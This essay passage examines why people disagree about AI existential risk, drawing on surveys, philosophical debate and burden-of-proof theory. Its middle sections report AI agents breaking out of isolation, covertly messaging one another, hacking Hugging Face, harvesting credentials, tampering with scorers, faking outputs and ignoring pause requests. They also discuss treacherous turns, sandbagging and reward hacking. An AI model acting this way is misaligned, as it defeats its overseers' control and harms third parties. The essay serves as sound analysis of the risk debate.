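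Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it, but his figures support this only weakly. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate the risks was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in the other. The causation could also run the other way, because people who worry about AI go into AI safety and learn its vocabulary, while people who think the subject is nonsense have no reason to read about it. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single AI safety fellowship, which would strengthen the correlation even if learning the terms had never changed anyone's mind.

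The survey also included a small experiment. Each expert read one of four short passages (three warnings about technology and an ordinary news story about AI), then rated the statements again. Their views barely shifted, and the data were too weak to show that the passages had any effect. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, and only 87 of the 111 experts got that far. But the result gives Ruth no reason to think that Tom would agree with her if only he knew the terminology.

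Only about a tenth of the people Field emailed replied, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject. The survey is also from early 2025, and Field warns that results in this area go out of date within a few years.

Of the experts, 43 per cent agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, yet 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. Those figures add up to 120, so at least a fifth of the experts must have agreed with both. Someone who tells Ruth that people exaggerate the risk may therefore still think it deserves serious work.

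### What they expect AI to do

Both groups in the forecasting study thought AI would probably outperform people at most mental work by 2100, but they disagreed about what would follow. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes much of this disagreement to four questions: how long AI will take to far exceed human ability in every relevant field, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction, whether killing everyone would still be hard for such a system, and how well society will respond to the danger.

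Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, reached a similar result from a very different source, the guests on Lex Fridman's interview podcast. They used several language models to break down what each guest said about AI into conclusions and premises, fill in unstated premises, and sort the premises into current facts, forecasts, claims about causes, definitions and values. They then compared optimists with pessimists to find the root disagreements, the ones that did not depend on any other.

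The main example on human extinction contrasts Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who puts the risk at effectively zero, with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts it at 99 per cent. LeCun argues that personal AI assistants will block manipulative AI much as spam filters block junk mail. He expects breakthroughs to spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting lead, and he says people have always found countermeasures to new technologies. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that such control would require the most complex software ever written to run without a single bug for a century or more while changing its own code, with no second chance after a failure.

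Both men think that human extinction would be unacceptable, and they agree on what AI can do at present. Their disagreement comes down to such questions as how fast AI will improve and whether we could recover from a failure. This seems to be typical. In an earlier version of the analysis, the root disagreements about extinction concerned causes about 37 per cent of the time, forecasts 27 per cent, current facts 19 per cent, definitions 17 per cent and values only about 1 per cent. (Values and definitions matter much more when the guests discuss whether people should have AI companions.)

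The small share for current facts is easy to misread, because "factual" here only means that the speaker presents a claim as already true. The earlier version's list of LeCun's factual premises includes the uncontroversial claim that jet engines became safe through decades of gradual improvement, but also "AI behavior can be controlled through design," which is a large part of what he and Yampolskiy are arguing about.

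People who dismiss AI risk also often argue that we could recover from a failure because humanity will pass several checkpoints at which it can stop. We could decline to build a dangerous AI, keep it away from weapons, keep control of the power and chips it needs, or switch it off. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set this argument out step by step and find it unconvincing. They think the later checkpoints would fail because a superintelligence could hack into systems, copy itself elsewhere and plan for our attempts to stop it. The first checkpoint, not building it, is more promising, but people would have to recognise the danger in time and competing companies would all have to hold back.

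Their reply works against someone who grants that the AI would be better than us at almost everything. Tom might grant only that it would be very clever, which doesn't obviously mean it could do all this. He would then disagree with them about how much intelligence can achieve without hands, factories or allies. Several of the forecasting sceptics shared this doubt and thought an AI would need strong physical abilities as well as mental ones to do severe harm.

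### What they count as evidence

LeCun's point about jet engines is a fact anyone can check, but it supports his conclusion only with the added premise that AI will become safe in the same way as other complex technologies. He left this premise unstated, so the models had to supply it. It works as a rule about which past cases count as evidence for what to expect from AI. Ruth could agree with everything he says about the history of jet engines and still reject that rule.

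The two groups in the forecasting study reasoned from different historical patterns. The sceptics tended to start from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, which makes rapid extinction improbable. The worried group started from the fact that when more intelligent species such as humans arrive, less intelligent ones have often gone extinct, as large mammals did on most continents. Learning more about either pattern would not settle which one to apply to AI.

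They also differed over long theoretical arguments, which the worried group trusted more. The sceptics were cautious because each added step is another chance to be wrong. If an argument has five steps and each has an 80 per cent chance of being right given the ones before it, the chance that all five are right is only about 33 per cent. But the worried group began the summary of its own position by claiming that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right. If survival depends on five safeguards and each has an 80 per cent chance of holding, the chance that they all hold is also about 33 per cent. Either side can therefore make the other's outcome look unlikely by describing it as the one with many steps, so Ruth and Tom first have to agree on which description fits.

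Some people apply a rule about evidence to only one side. After reading a passage that extrapolated AI progress from a graph, one of Field's respondents objected that trends "cannot be used to predict the future". He has a point about careless extrapolation. But if he means it as a general rule, he also can't argue that AI will be safe because earlier technologies were, since that argument relies on a trend too.

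A later check on the 2022 tournament gives some evidence of how well these habits work. The You On AI Field Guide reports that by September 2025 both groups had badly underestimated short-term progress in AI, and that the superforecasters had given only a 9.7 per cent chance to AI test results that had since occurred. That should make the sceptics less sure that AI will change slowly. It is much weaker evidence about whether a capable AI would be dangerous, the question on which they differed most from the experts.

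A reader who commented on the institute's summary was harsher on Ruth's side. He wrote that if a long argument fails to persuade clever people with good forecasting records, that is a very strong sign that it isn't good enough. The failure is some evidence against the argument, and people who worry about AI should take it seriously. But the institute picked its sceptics because they disagreed strongly with the worried group. A better test would be to try the argument on van Inwagen's neutral agnostic, and the study included nobody like that.

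### Whom they trust

Tom also told Ruth that researchers gain money and attention by raising alarm. Many well-known critics say something similar. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher, has questioned the credibility of people who praise AI's potential, invest heavily in it and then warn that it could destroy us. *Nature* argued in a 2023 editorial that doomsday talk helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening calls for regulation.

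The studies hardly measured distrust, so it is hard to tell how much of the disagreement comes from it. None of Field's nine statements is about whether the people who warn about AI are honest. The five types of premise in Koçak and colleagues' analysis don't include a separate one for trust, so a guest who thinks the researchers are exaggerating would show up as disagreeing about facts or causes. The best hint comes from the forecasting study, where one of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. People seem to rely heavily on others they already trust, who may in turn be relying on them.

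Tom might also distrust the people who answer the critics. He might point out that a co-author of the paper criticising the checkpoints argument works for the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023. That would be a good reason to read the paper more carefully, but he could still follow each step of its reasoning himself.

### What they would do about it

Two people can give the same probability of catastrophe and want to do different things about it. The sceptics in the forecasting study put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at about 0.12 per cent, or 1 in 800, and many of them found their own figures worryingly high. If the catastrophe killed all 8 billion people now alive, that chance would mean about 9.6 million expected deaths. Someone who accepts that figure could support a good deal of safety testing, or could say that the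 money would save more lives if spent on malaria.

A popular argument of this second sort is that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does through bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct it as the claim that talk of extinction has four effects: it attracts investment, lets technology executives dominate the debate, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about systems that don't exist yet. For each effect, they ask whether it is real, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would draw attention away from present harms.

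They find little support for the argument. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains that more simply. In 2024 the governor of California signed laws against deepfakes and vetoed a bill about catastrophic risk, the opposite of what we would expect if the argument were right. They concede that some trade-offs are likely. Their evidence shows that people kept paying attention to present harms, but it can't show how much more attention those harms would have received if nobody had mentioned extinction.

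Even if the distraction is real, it adds to *C*, the cost, in the formula for when a precaution is worth taking, but doesn't change *p*, the probability of a catastrophe. Ruth would therefore be wasting her time if she answered with another experiment on misbehaving AI. She would do better to ask Tom which present harms concern him and whether some precautions, such as independent testing, would help with both those harms and catastrophic risk.

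The third argument Swoboda and colleagues examine is that AI can threaten humanity only through human failings such as carelessness, greed or malice. On this view, we already have good reasons to guard against those failings, so we have little need to study scenarios in which an AI takes over. Swoboda and colleagues accept that reducing ordinary human failings would prevent many serious risks, but they reject the conclusion because we may need to study takeover scenarios to learn which failings matter most. And if every accident counts as a human failing because somebody should have been more careful, then the premise is true of all technology and doesn't help us decide what to do.

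### Calling it denialism

Yampolskiy titled a 2021 paper on objections to AI risk *AI Risk Denialism*. The title invites comparison with climate change denial. Field makes a similar comparison, warning that scepticism about AI safety could delay action, as scepticism about climate science did. Yampolskiy also argues that expertise in one branch of AI doesn't make someone an expert in AI safety, just as a software developer isn't necessarily an expert in computer security. That is a fair reply to anyone who says the risk can't be real because a famous AI researcher dismisses it.

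When people call a view "denialism", they explain why others believe something false before anyone has shown that it is false. If Ruth calls Tom a denier, she has diagnosed him but hasn't answered his objection about the rigged test. The same thing happens in the other direction. The commenter who thought the superforecasters' verdict so damaging added that people in AI safety have a motive to believe in the risk, because if they are right they may be among the most important people in history. He may well be right about their motive, but the risk could still be real.

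The comparison with climate change is also weaker than it looks. Climate scientists broadly agree that human activity is warming the planet, and they have long records of measurements to show it. Informed people give probabilities of an AI catastrophe that differ by a factor of more than a hundred, and no such catastrophe has ever happened. The word would also apply equally to a superforecaster who says 0.12 per cent and names the test result that would alarm him, a researcher who thinks the money would be better spent on the problem of biased software, and somebody whom nothing would persuade. These people have very little in common, and Ruth will need to have a different conversation with each of them.

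## Whether the case for AI risk itself answers to evidence

Before Ruth calls Tom dogmatic, he is entitled to ask her what she would expect to see if she were wrong, which is the question she planned to ask him. Suppose she says that AI systems would behave well in tests, and Tom tells her about a system that has passed every test so far. She replies that a dangerous system would pass them too, because it would know that people switch off systems that fail. Ruth now seems to be the one who has a reply to anything that could happen.

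### The treacherous turn

Ruth's reply comes from *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom argues that we might not make a powerful AI safe by testing it repeatedly in a closed, simulated environment and releasing it only if it behaves well. In what he calls the treacherous turn, an AI whose goals conflict with ours might behave well in order to get out, and turn on us only when it was too strong for us to stop.

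Danaher (2015), in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, compares Bostrom's answer with an argument about God. Some suffering looks pointless, such as that of a deer burning in a forest fire with nobody there to see it, and many philosophers have taken such suffering as evidence against a perfectly good and all-powerful God. Sceptical theists reply that we cannot tell which suffering is pointless, because God may have reasons beyond our understanding. In both cases, somebody infers how things are from how they seem, and a believer blocks the inference by appealing to a mind far cleverer than ours.

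Critics think that sceptical theism undermines moral decisions. If you can't tell which suffering serves a greater good, you can't tell whether to untie a bleeding child whom someone has tied to a tree. Danaher thinks the treacherous turn creates a narrower problem, because it affects only what we can believe about AI. But Bostrom also suggests that an AI might hide its intelligence by failing hard tests on purpose. If so, Danaher says, a dangerous AI may already exist, and he offers Google's self-driving car and Watson, IBM's quiz-playing computer, as candidates.

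Danaher sees two ways to take this. The first treats it as a reductio, an argument that shows a position to be absurd. We rely on tests with AI as with other technology, and refusing to learn from them is like David Hume's doubt about whether the sun will rise tomorrow, applied only to AI. The second accepts Bostrom's reasoning and concludes that Bostrom isn't worried enough. On this view, we should stop all AI research and hope that no AI has fooled us already. Danaher does not choose between them, and he says that legitimate concerns about AI can survive his criticism.

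Ruth can avoid both conclusions if she gives the treacherous turn a probability instead of using it to answer every objection. Suppose, with invented figures, that she gives a new system an 80 per cent chance of being safe, a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous but bad at hiding it, and a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous and good at hiding it. Safe systems and good hiders always pass a test, while bad hiders pass one time in five. One pass lowers her estimate that the system is dangerous from 20 per cent to 13, and a second lowers it to 11.5. Further passes barely lower her estimate, and no number of them can bring it below 11.1 per cent.

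Tom had the same problem in reverse with the reporters he suspected of exaggerating. Like him, Ruth needs a different kind of evidence. She could look for a test that the system cannot recognise, or a record of its reasoning that it did not expect anyone to read.

Ruth must count the tests that AI systems pass as well as the ones they fail, just as Tom had to count more than the quiet years. Someone who thinks every dangerous AI would hide its danger perfectly cannot use failed tests as evidence of danger, because on that view a dangerous system would never fail one.

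The comparison with God also fails in one way that helps Ruth. AI systems improve by stages, whereas nobody supposes that God was once bad at keeping secrets. Unless an AI becomes a skilled deceiver all at once, there should be a time when AI systems try to deceive people and do it badly. Bostrom thinks this time could be very short, because an AI that thought of deceiving us might quickly hide the thought. People can investigate how long it lasts.

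### Whether anything could count against it

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue that if anyone trains a superintelligent AI by methods like today's, it will have goals very unlike ours and will kill everyone in pursuing them. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of the AI company Mechanize, wrote a hostile reply, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, in which they complain that the book offers parables and analogies where it needs evidence. They do not demand to see an unfriendly superintelligence, but they say that a theory about how training works should have consequences for the systems we have now, and that nobody can test it if it has none until the disaster.

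Yudkowsky and Soares think that friendly talk from a chatbot is weak evidence of good intentions, because its makers trained it repeatedly until it talked that way. Barnett and colleagues answer that you could be just as suspicious of a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office. The cookies could be a plot to poison everyone, but it would be silly to worry without a particular reason to think so. This is a good point, but we know a great deal about coworkers, and unlike chatbots, they haven't been through thousands of rounds of training to seem friendly.

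The essay's best evidence comes from the book's own online appendix, which lists six kinds of bad behaviour as signs of "alien drives". The examples include a model that used blackmail, another that called itself "MechaHitler", and chatbots that drove users into delusions. Barnett and colleagues point out that people do all these things, so the examples fit "human drives" better. They add that such behaviour is rare.

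If the critics are right about the examples, the alien-drives theory does have consequences we can check, so they can't claim both that it fails its tests and that it has none. Their fairer complaint is that its defenders decide what it predicts only after seeing the result. A commenter on the essay also objected that drives don't have to be alien to be dangerous, since a single human with superhuman intelligence would be a serious threat too.

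Barnett and colleagues also dispute Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison of training to evolution, which gave people a taste for ice cream that nobody could have predicted. They reply that evolution acts only through genes, which contain nothing an animal learns during its life, whereas training directly adjusts every connection in an AI's network. They think training is more like bringing up a child. Someone raised in a culture where everybody thinks it wrong to lend money at interest will very probably think so too.

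Barnett and colleagues expect AI to become safe the way cars and planes did, through repeated testing and repair. Yudkowsky and Soares say we get only one try, because a superintelligence that turned on us would win. Barnett and colleagues answer that, for a long period, AIs will be able to resist control in some circumstances but will be nowhere near able to take over, and that we can learn from our mistakes then. Their own theory therefore implies predictions about the next few years, whatever they think of Yudkowsky's.

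The journalist Sigal Samuel makes a different charge in her Vox article *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview*. She compares reading the book and its critics to looking at the drawing that can be seen as a rabbit or a duck. She found each side compelling in turn but could not hold both in mind. She concluded that each side had a worldview, a bundle of assumptions, values and ways of interpreting evidence that fit together so well that a faulty part is hard to spot. Despite the headline, this applies as much to the people who think AI is a normal technology as to the people who think it will kill us.

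Her remedy is to break each story into its parts. A Lawfare review of the book does some of this and identifies three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open: how hard it is to give an AI the goals we want, whether an AI with the wrong goals would succeed in overthrowing us, and what will happen before the first superhuman system is built. Evidence on the third question is already coming in.

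### What past behaviour can show

Tom may prefer to set theories aside and judge by what he can see, which is that AI systems have not killed everyone and that most of them behave politely. Yudkowsky, in *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology*, attacks this reasoning with a parable about a financier, Bernie Bankman. Everyone who has withdrawn money from Bankman's scheme after two years has received 144 per cent of what they put in. His spokesman argues that the next investors will therefore get the same, and that only someone too attached to theories could doubt it.

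An epistemologist replies that predicting future investors' returns from past investors' returns requires a theory. Nobody has observed whether Bankman is honest or a crook, and both theories explain the payments, because a crook would also pay early investors to attract more.

The spokesman then boasts that his prediction is the scientific one because two years could prove it wrong, whereas the epistemologist won't say when the scheme will collapse. Yudkowsky replies that a claim isn't more credible just because it is easier to refute. For example, one toss of a fair coin has an even chance of refuting the claim that it always lands heads, while no single toss can refute the claim that it is fair.

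This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that "hard to refute" means "false". But the parable favours Ruth, because most people already have good reasons to suspect Bankman. They know that hardly anyone earns 20 per cent every year honestly, and that swindlers often pay old investors with new investors' money. There is no similar record of AIs that behaved well for years and then turned on their makers, so Ruth has to draw her reasons from how training works and from what AI systems do when they have a chance to cheat. Yudkowsky's epistemologist would agree, since he advises arguing about how the world works and not about who is more empirical.

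Readers of the parable disagreed about whether anyone reasons like the spokesman. One offered the Mechanize essay as an example. Another replied that Barnett and colleagues do use theory, because they ask what we would expect to see if AI systems had alien drives and compare that with what we do see. That seems right about their argument over drives. It is less true of their argument that AI systems will keep getting more controllable because they became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5. A cleverer system might be able to fake the improvement.

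### Tests short of a disaster

A claim about a future disaster can be partly tested even though nobody can run the full test. An engineer who says that a bridge will collapse under a full load may not know which lorry will cause the collapse, but she should be able to predict roughly how far the bridge will bend under half the load. If it bends much less than that, she should worry less.

Yudkowsky's parable includes a rough set of stages that could be checked against evidence. At first, AI models are too simple to have plans. Then they talk about silly plans for wiping out humanity, and companies train them to stop. Later models have more coherent goals, which training may still be able to remove. The next models know what their trainers want to see and show it to them, and the final ones act because they expect to win. A model that hides its goals looks just like one that training has made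 safe, so good behavior can't be used to tell them apart. But if Yudkowsky is right, there should be other signs before then, with models becoming good at working out what their testers are looking for and some breaking rules to achieve their goals.

Some people on Ruth's side accept such signs only as evidence of danger. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, an essay answering a blogger who had criticised the book, says that we can look for schemes in a model's private notes and do find them. But even if everything looked fine, it adds, "I would not believe LLMs are aligned" (that today's language models have the goals we want). The writer may only mean that good results would not be enough to convince him. If good results wouldn't lower his estimate of the risk at all, though, bad results should not raise it.

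The blogger Bentham's Bulldog is unusually explicit about what he expects. He thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that we build superintelligent AI. If we do, he gives a 30 per cent chance that ordinary training leaves it dangerous, then 30 per cent that better methods also fail, 40 per cent that we don't catch the danger and stop it, and 80 per cent that the AI could defeat us. Multiplying these gives 2.6 per cent, which he finds alarmingly high. The 40 per cent figure depends on his prediction that there would be near misses, in which dangerous AIs tried something terrible before they were strong enough to succeed and gave people a reason to shut them down.

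### Cheating and knowing about the test

Reward hacking means earning the reward for a task in a way its designers did not intend. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an old example, an AI in a boat-racing game that kept hitting the same targets for points and never finished the race. METR (2025) read the chains of thought of several more recent models, which are the reasoning they write out before acting, and found that the models cheated even though they seemed to know that users did not want them to.

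People who worry about AI expected this result, because they have long said that training won't reliably produce the goals developers intend. But Barnett and colleagues also list reward hacking among the most plausible future risks, since current systems already do it. The result therefore gives little reason to favor one side over the other. It counts mainly against people who thought AI would simply do what users asked.

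OpenAI found that more elaborate cheating became more common during one training run, and that the training then reinforced it. This fits Barnett and colleagues' argument that you get what you train for, since the training rewarded cheating and the model learned to cheat. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that nobody at OpenAI intended to train a model that cheats.

An AI could not carry out a treacherous turn without something like evaluation awareness, the ability to tell that it is being tested. OpenAI describes agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) that reasoned about how they would be graded on a test. Some looked up the research paper about the test and concluded that a correct answer would count only if they reached it in the approved way. They were wrong, because OpenAI's version of the test did not check how answers were reached.

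Ruth's side expected AI systems to acquire this ability. Barnett and colleagues made no forecast about it in their essay, but their point about the cookies depends on having no particular reason to suspect pretence. An AI that studies its examiners gives us a reason, though a modest one. These agents had an ability that a treacherous AI would need, but they used it to try to get a better mark, not to look trustworthy until someone released them.

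### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit weaknesses in software. It had given them weaker safeguards than its public products have. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some may have had no solution. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they found a way to leave each other messages, got online, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

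METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, used about 1,300 transcripts to investigate the agents' behaviour. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that around 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 joined the attack. The most common reason they gave in their chains of thought was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick or tamper with it. This differs slightly from the first accounts, such as Fortune (2026), which in late July described the agents as looking for answers and just completing a task. Anyone who had already concluded that the incident proved one side right would have had to reconsider.

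Tom cannot easily say that researchers rigged this incident, because Hugging Face reported the break-in on 16 July, five days before OpenAI announced that its agents were involved. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, which weakens the objection that this was one company's mistake. Tom has a stronger case if he says that OpenAI made trouble likely by giving persistent agents impossible tasks and weak safeguards. OpenAI itself says that the impossible tasks were a key cause.

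The most specific success for people worried about AI risk is the prediction, from the theory of instrumental convergence, that agents with different final goals will pursue many of the same intermediate goals. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting passwords, information and access that might be useful to the group. This roughly matches the theory, and people who think of AI as a tool did not predict it. But the agents were trying to pass a test over a matter of days, which is very different from trying to control the world.

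The critics can also claim some success. Barnett and colleagues expected a period in which AIs could cause trouble without being able to take over, and Bentham's Bulldog expected near misses, though more sinister ones than the break-in. Afterwards, OpenAI quarantined the model mainly responsible, delayed its largest training runs and strengthened its safeguards. This is the process of trial and repair that Barnett and colleagues describe.

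OpenAI was slow to start the repair. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving messages, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several warnings. In early July, OpenAI rebuilt the server the agents were using for messages, without realising what the messages meant. By 8 July the agents had set up a new message board. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the break-in until 20 July. There was time to learn from mistakes, as the critics had said, but OpenAI used much of it badly.

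The incident should make Tom slightly more confident in Ruth's view. If he thinks it three times as likely on her view as on his own, his probability that she is right should rise from 1 per cent to about 3 per cent. He could reasonably choose a lower ratio, because careless testing explains much of what happened, but he would have more trouble defending a ratio of exactly 1, which would mean the incident was no evidence either way.

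### What counts against the worried view

Ruth should also consider the observations that count against AI risk. Millions of people use AI systems every day, often in situations unlike anything in their training, and they rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues say that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models or how easily companies would make such capable systems friendly. If Ruth once expected this to be very hard, she should have lowered her estimate of the risk when it turned out to be fairly easy.

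Even in the Hugging Face incident, METR and Redwood found that agents only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. In a representative example of the worst cases, an agent proposed a malicious software change and described it misleadingly. Agents faked the output of a command in more than 7 per cent of the transcripts, but all the fakes the investigators saw were easy to notice.

Ruth will object that investigators can report only the fakes they notice. She is right, and this limits how much the finding should lower her estimate. The finding should still lower it somewhat, because the investigators also had the agents' chains of thought, where the agents discussed their cheating quite openly. One wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and then kept reasoning about how to reach its goal. As far as anyone can tell, these agents were still clumsy at deception.

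They were not very good at pursuing a common plan either. OpenAI describes them getting in each other's way and ignoring requests to pause. Many already had the correct answers before they attacked Hugging Face, and the attack did not improve their scores, so a patient schemer would have stopped much earlier.

OpenAI also says in its technical report that the safeguards on its public products would have detected that the behaviour was unsafe. Tom may quote this, but he should discount it as he discounts claims from researchers who benefit from alarm. METR and Redwood did not check the claim, because their agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether the safeguards worked.

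### Naming the evidence in advance

Ruth and Tom can each apply the same test to themselves by writing down, before the next result arrives, what would raise their estimate of the risk, what would lower it, and by how much. Ruth might say that her estimate would rise if independent investigators found agents hiding a purpose unrelated to their task. It would fall if the next two generations of more capable models cheated less, even with no sign that anyone was watching. Tom could name the same results but give different numbers.

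A person's current estimate of the risk should equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose Ruth puts the risk at 20 per cent and says she would raise it to 35 if investigators found a hidden purpose within two years. If she gives this a one in four chance, then two years without such a discovery must lower her estimate to 15 per cent, because a quarter of 35 plus three quarters of 15 is 20. If she says she would stay at 20, she is treating the discovery as evidence but not its absence. Suppose Tom starts at 1 per cent, would rise to 8, and gives the discovery a 5 per cent chance. Two years without it should lower his estimate to about 0.6 per cent.

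They should also agree on who will decide whether a purpose was hidden, since people can argue about that for years. Then they should date the paper and swap copies. If Ruth can think of nothing that would lower her estimate, or Tom of nothing that would raise his, the other may fairly wonder whether that estimate is dogmatic.

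## Whether justification is owed to someone who refuses evidence

Suppose Ruth lists what would change her mind about AI risk, and Tom, asked to do the same, lists nothing. He says that because she is making the claim, she should keep giving him reasons until he is satisfied. They have already spent several evenings on this, and Ruth wonders whether she owes him another.

*Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness* (Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster, 2012) uses the term "dialectical burden" for a requirement to give other people arguments for a claim in a discussion. This is separate from the requirement to have sufficient evidence for the claim oneself. Tom is trying to put a dialectical burden on her, and philosophers disagree about when somebody can do that just by asking.

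### Two rules for answering a challenge

Rescorla (2009), in *Epistemic and dialectical regress*, defends dialectical egalitarianism, the view that a speaker must defend or withdraw any assertion that somebody challenges. The challenger needs no particular reason for doubt, so asking "Why think that?" is enough.

Dialectical foundationalists think that some assertions are exempt from the usual duty to give reasons. *The Burden of Proof in Philosophical Persuasion Dialogue* (Rhode, 2017) calls these claims "privileged" and says that the speaker must support or retract them only if the other person has given support for their negation. If you say that the sky is blue by day and I ask why you think so, an egalitarian will expect you to answer, but a foundationalist will expect me to first give some reason to think that it isn't blue. Other candidates for privilege are claims about what you feel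 or see in front of you, simple arithmetic, and whatever counts as common knowledge in your community. Rhode's example of this last kind is "The Earth is flat", so a privileged claim can be false.

The philosopher Robert Brandom holds a related view called default and challenge. As Heyndels (2019) explains in *A Regress of Justification?*, Brandom treats claims such as "I have ten fingers" and "There have been black dogs" as "innocent until proven guilty". When someone properly challenges a claim, the speaker can give a further reason, cite another person's authority, or rely on being a good observer. The speaker can also ask the challenger to justify the challenge. Michael Williams, who holds a similar view, says a proper challenge gives evidence that the claim is false or grounds for suspecting that the speaker reached it unreliably.

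To see the difference, suppose Ruth makes the claims in the left-hand column below, and Tom answers each only by asking why he should believe it.

| Ruth's claim | Egalitarian rule | Default-and-challenge rule |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI might escape human control. | Ruth must give a reason. | Ruth must give a reason, because many informed people doubt this. |
| AI agents have already got out of a test and broken into another company. | Ruth must give a reason. | Ruth must give a reason, because Tom may not have heard of it. |
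| Both companies said so. | Ruth must give a reason. | Ruth must give a reason, because Tom can fairly ask how she knows. |
| I read their statements this morning. | Ruth must give a reason. | Tom must give a reason to doubt it. |
| I clearly remember reading them. | Ruth must give a reason, and so on. | Ruth has no need to say this. |

Under the egalitarian rule, the questions stop only when Tom accepts something or gets bored, or when Ruth withdraws. Under the default-and-challenge rule, they stop at the fourth claim unless Tom can say something like "That website was a fake", in which case Ruth has to answer him again.

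In their real conversations, Tom not only asked why but also asserted that the researchers had rigged the laboratory test. Under the egalitarian rule, he must defend or withdraw that assertion if Ruth challenges it. *Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place (2008)* argues that everyone in a reasoned discussion usually has to support their own claims, and that burdens falling on only one side, as in law and formal debate, are exceptions. Tom may ask as many questions as he likes, but he cannot say "There is nothing to worry about" and expect only Ruth to give reasons.

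### Who gets the default

The default-and-challenge rule is much less help with AI risk than with ten fingers, because each side will claim that its own view is the default. Tom can say that new technologies are manageable until somebody shows otherwise, and Ruth can say that a machine cleverer than its makers is dangerous until somebody shows that it is safe. People at an AI safety conference may also take very different things for granted than people in Tom's office do.

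Sinnott-Armstrong (2026), in *Burden of Proof in Philosophy*, considers rules that assign the burden by the form of a claim, by people's degree of belief, or by consequences, and concludes that they all fail. "AI is dangerous" and "AI is safe" have the same form, so a rule based on form can't decide between them. If the burden falls on whoever's mistake would do more harm, Ruth will mention extinction, and Tom will mention the medicines that people might never discover if they slowed AI down. They would have to settle much of the original dispute before they could apply the rule.

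Leite, who ties being justified to being able to justify, offers a more exact test for when a speaker may stop giving reasons. The speaker must correctly and responsibly believe there is no reason to doubt the claim. Perrine, in *Justification, Justifying, and Leite’s Localism*, objects that this would let people refuse to answer good questions. In one of Leite's examples, a woman tells her spouse that her sister is unhappy at work, and the spouse asks why she thinks so. She has just heard it from her mother, and there may be no reason to doubt it, but she should still answer. Similarly, if Ruth had studied AI risk carefully and happened to be right, Leite's test might let her refuse to answer Tom's first "why?".

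In *Trading one Kind of Dogmatism for Another*, Cíntora and Ornelas (2013) make a broader complaint against Michael Williams, who thinks it unfair that the sceptic may always demand evidence while the speaker must always supply it. They reply that the speaker took on that burden by claiming to know something. Moving the burden to the challenger gives nobody a positive reason to believe the claim, so they think a "default entitlement" is really a dogma. This seems too harsh for claims about black dogs, but fair for most of what Ruth and Tom disagree on.

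The best rule may depend on what the speaker is trying to do. Rhode classified 110 articles in analytic philosophy and found that 95 per cent aimed to persuade an opponent. He argues that anyone with this aim has to adopt the egalitarian rule in practice. Telling someone that a premise they question needs no defence is a poor way to persuade them. While Ruth is trying to persuade Tom, she should therefore follow the egalitarian rule, even though it allows him to question her for ever. A criminal court, by contrast, has to reach a verdict even if the evidence is incomplete, so it presumes innocence.

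### Keeping a belief one cannot defend to everyone

A questioner who keeps asking can use the egalitarian rule to force a speaker into Agrippa's trilemma. Rescorla thinks this is harmless because he is an egalitarian only about conversation. He is a foundationalist about justified belief, so he thinks justification can end even if the questions continue. For example, Alston's belief about the milk can rest on his seeing it, however long someone questions him.

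Rhode adds that the endless questions arise only if somebody keeps asking them, and few people do. Those few show, in Rescorla's words, "the unfortunate fact that there is simply no reasoning with some people". Rhode sees no obvious reason why someone who fails to establish a claim to another person must stop believing it. If they had to, a child could take away most of what his parents know by continuing to ask questions.

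So Ruth can stop relying on a claim in conversation with Tom and still believe it. But Rescorla's view does not make her belief justified, and Tom's questions, even if tedious, may help her see where it is poorly supported.

### Showing instead of telling

Bronner (2013), in *Assertions Only?*, argues that a speaker can defend an assertion by showing something, whereas Rescorla assumes that a speaker can do so only by making another assertion. If I say that my pocket watch is broken and you ask why you should believe me, I can answer by showing you its smashed face. You can't then ask me to justify the watch, because a watch is neither true nor false. What I show you need not be conclusive. If I say that Billy has been eating the cookies again, an empty jar and a trail of crumbs to his room are a good enough answer.

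Bronner also uses a story Rescorla tells about the pianist Edward Steuermann. A man told Steuermann he had written an essay to show why nobody could play twelve-tone music from memory. Steuermann said that he did play it from memory. The man was silent for a moment and then said, "You're lying." Making more assertions to this man would have been pointless, but Steuermann could have sat down at the piano and played.

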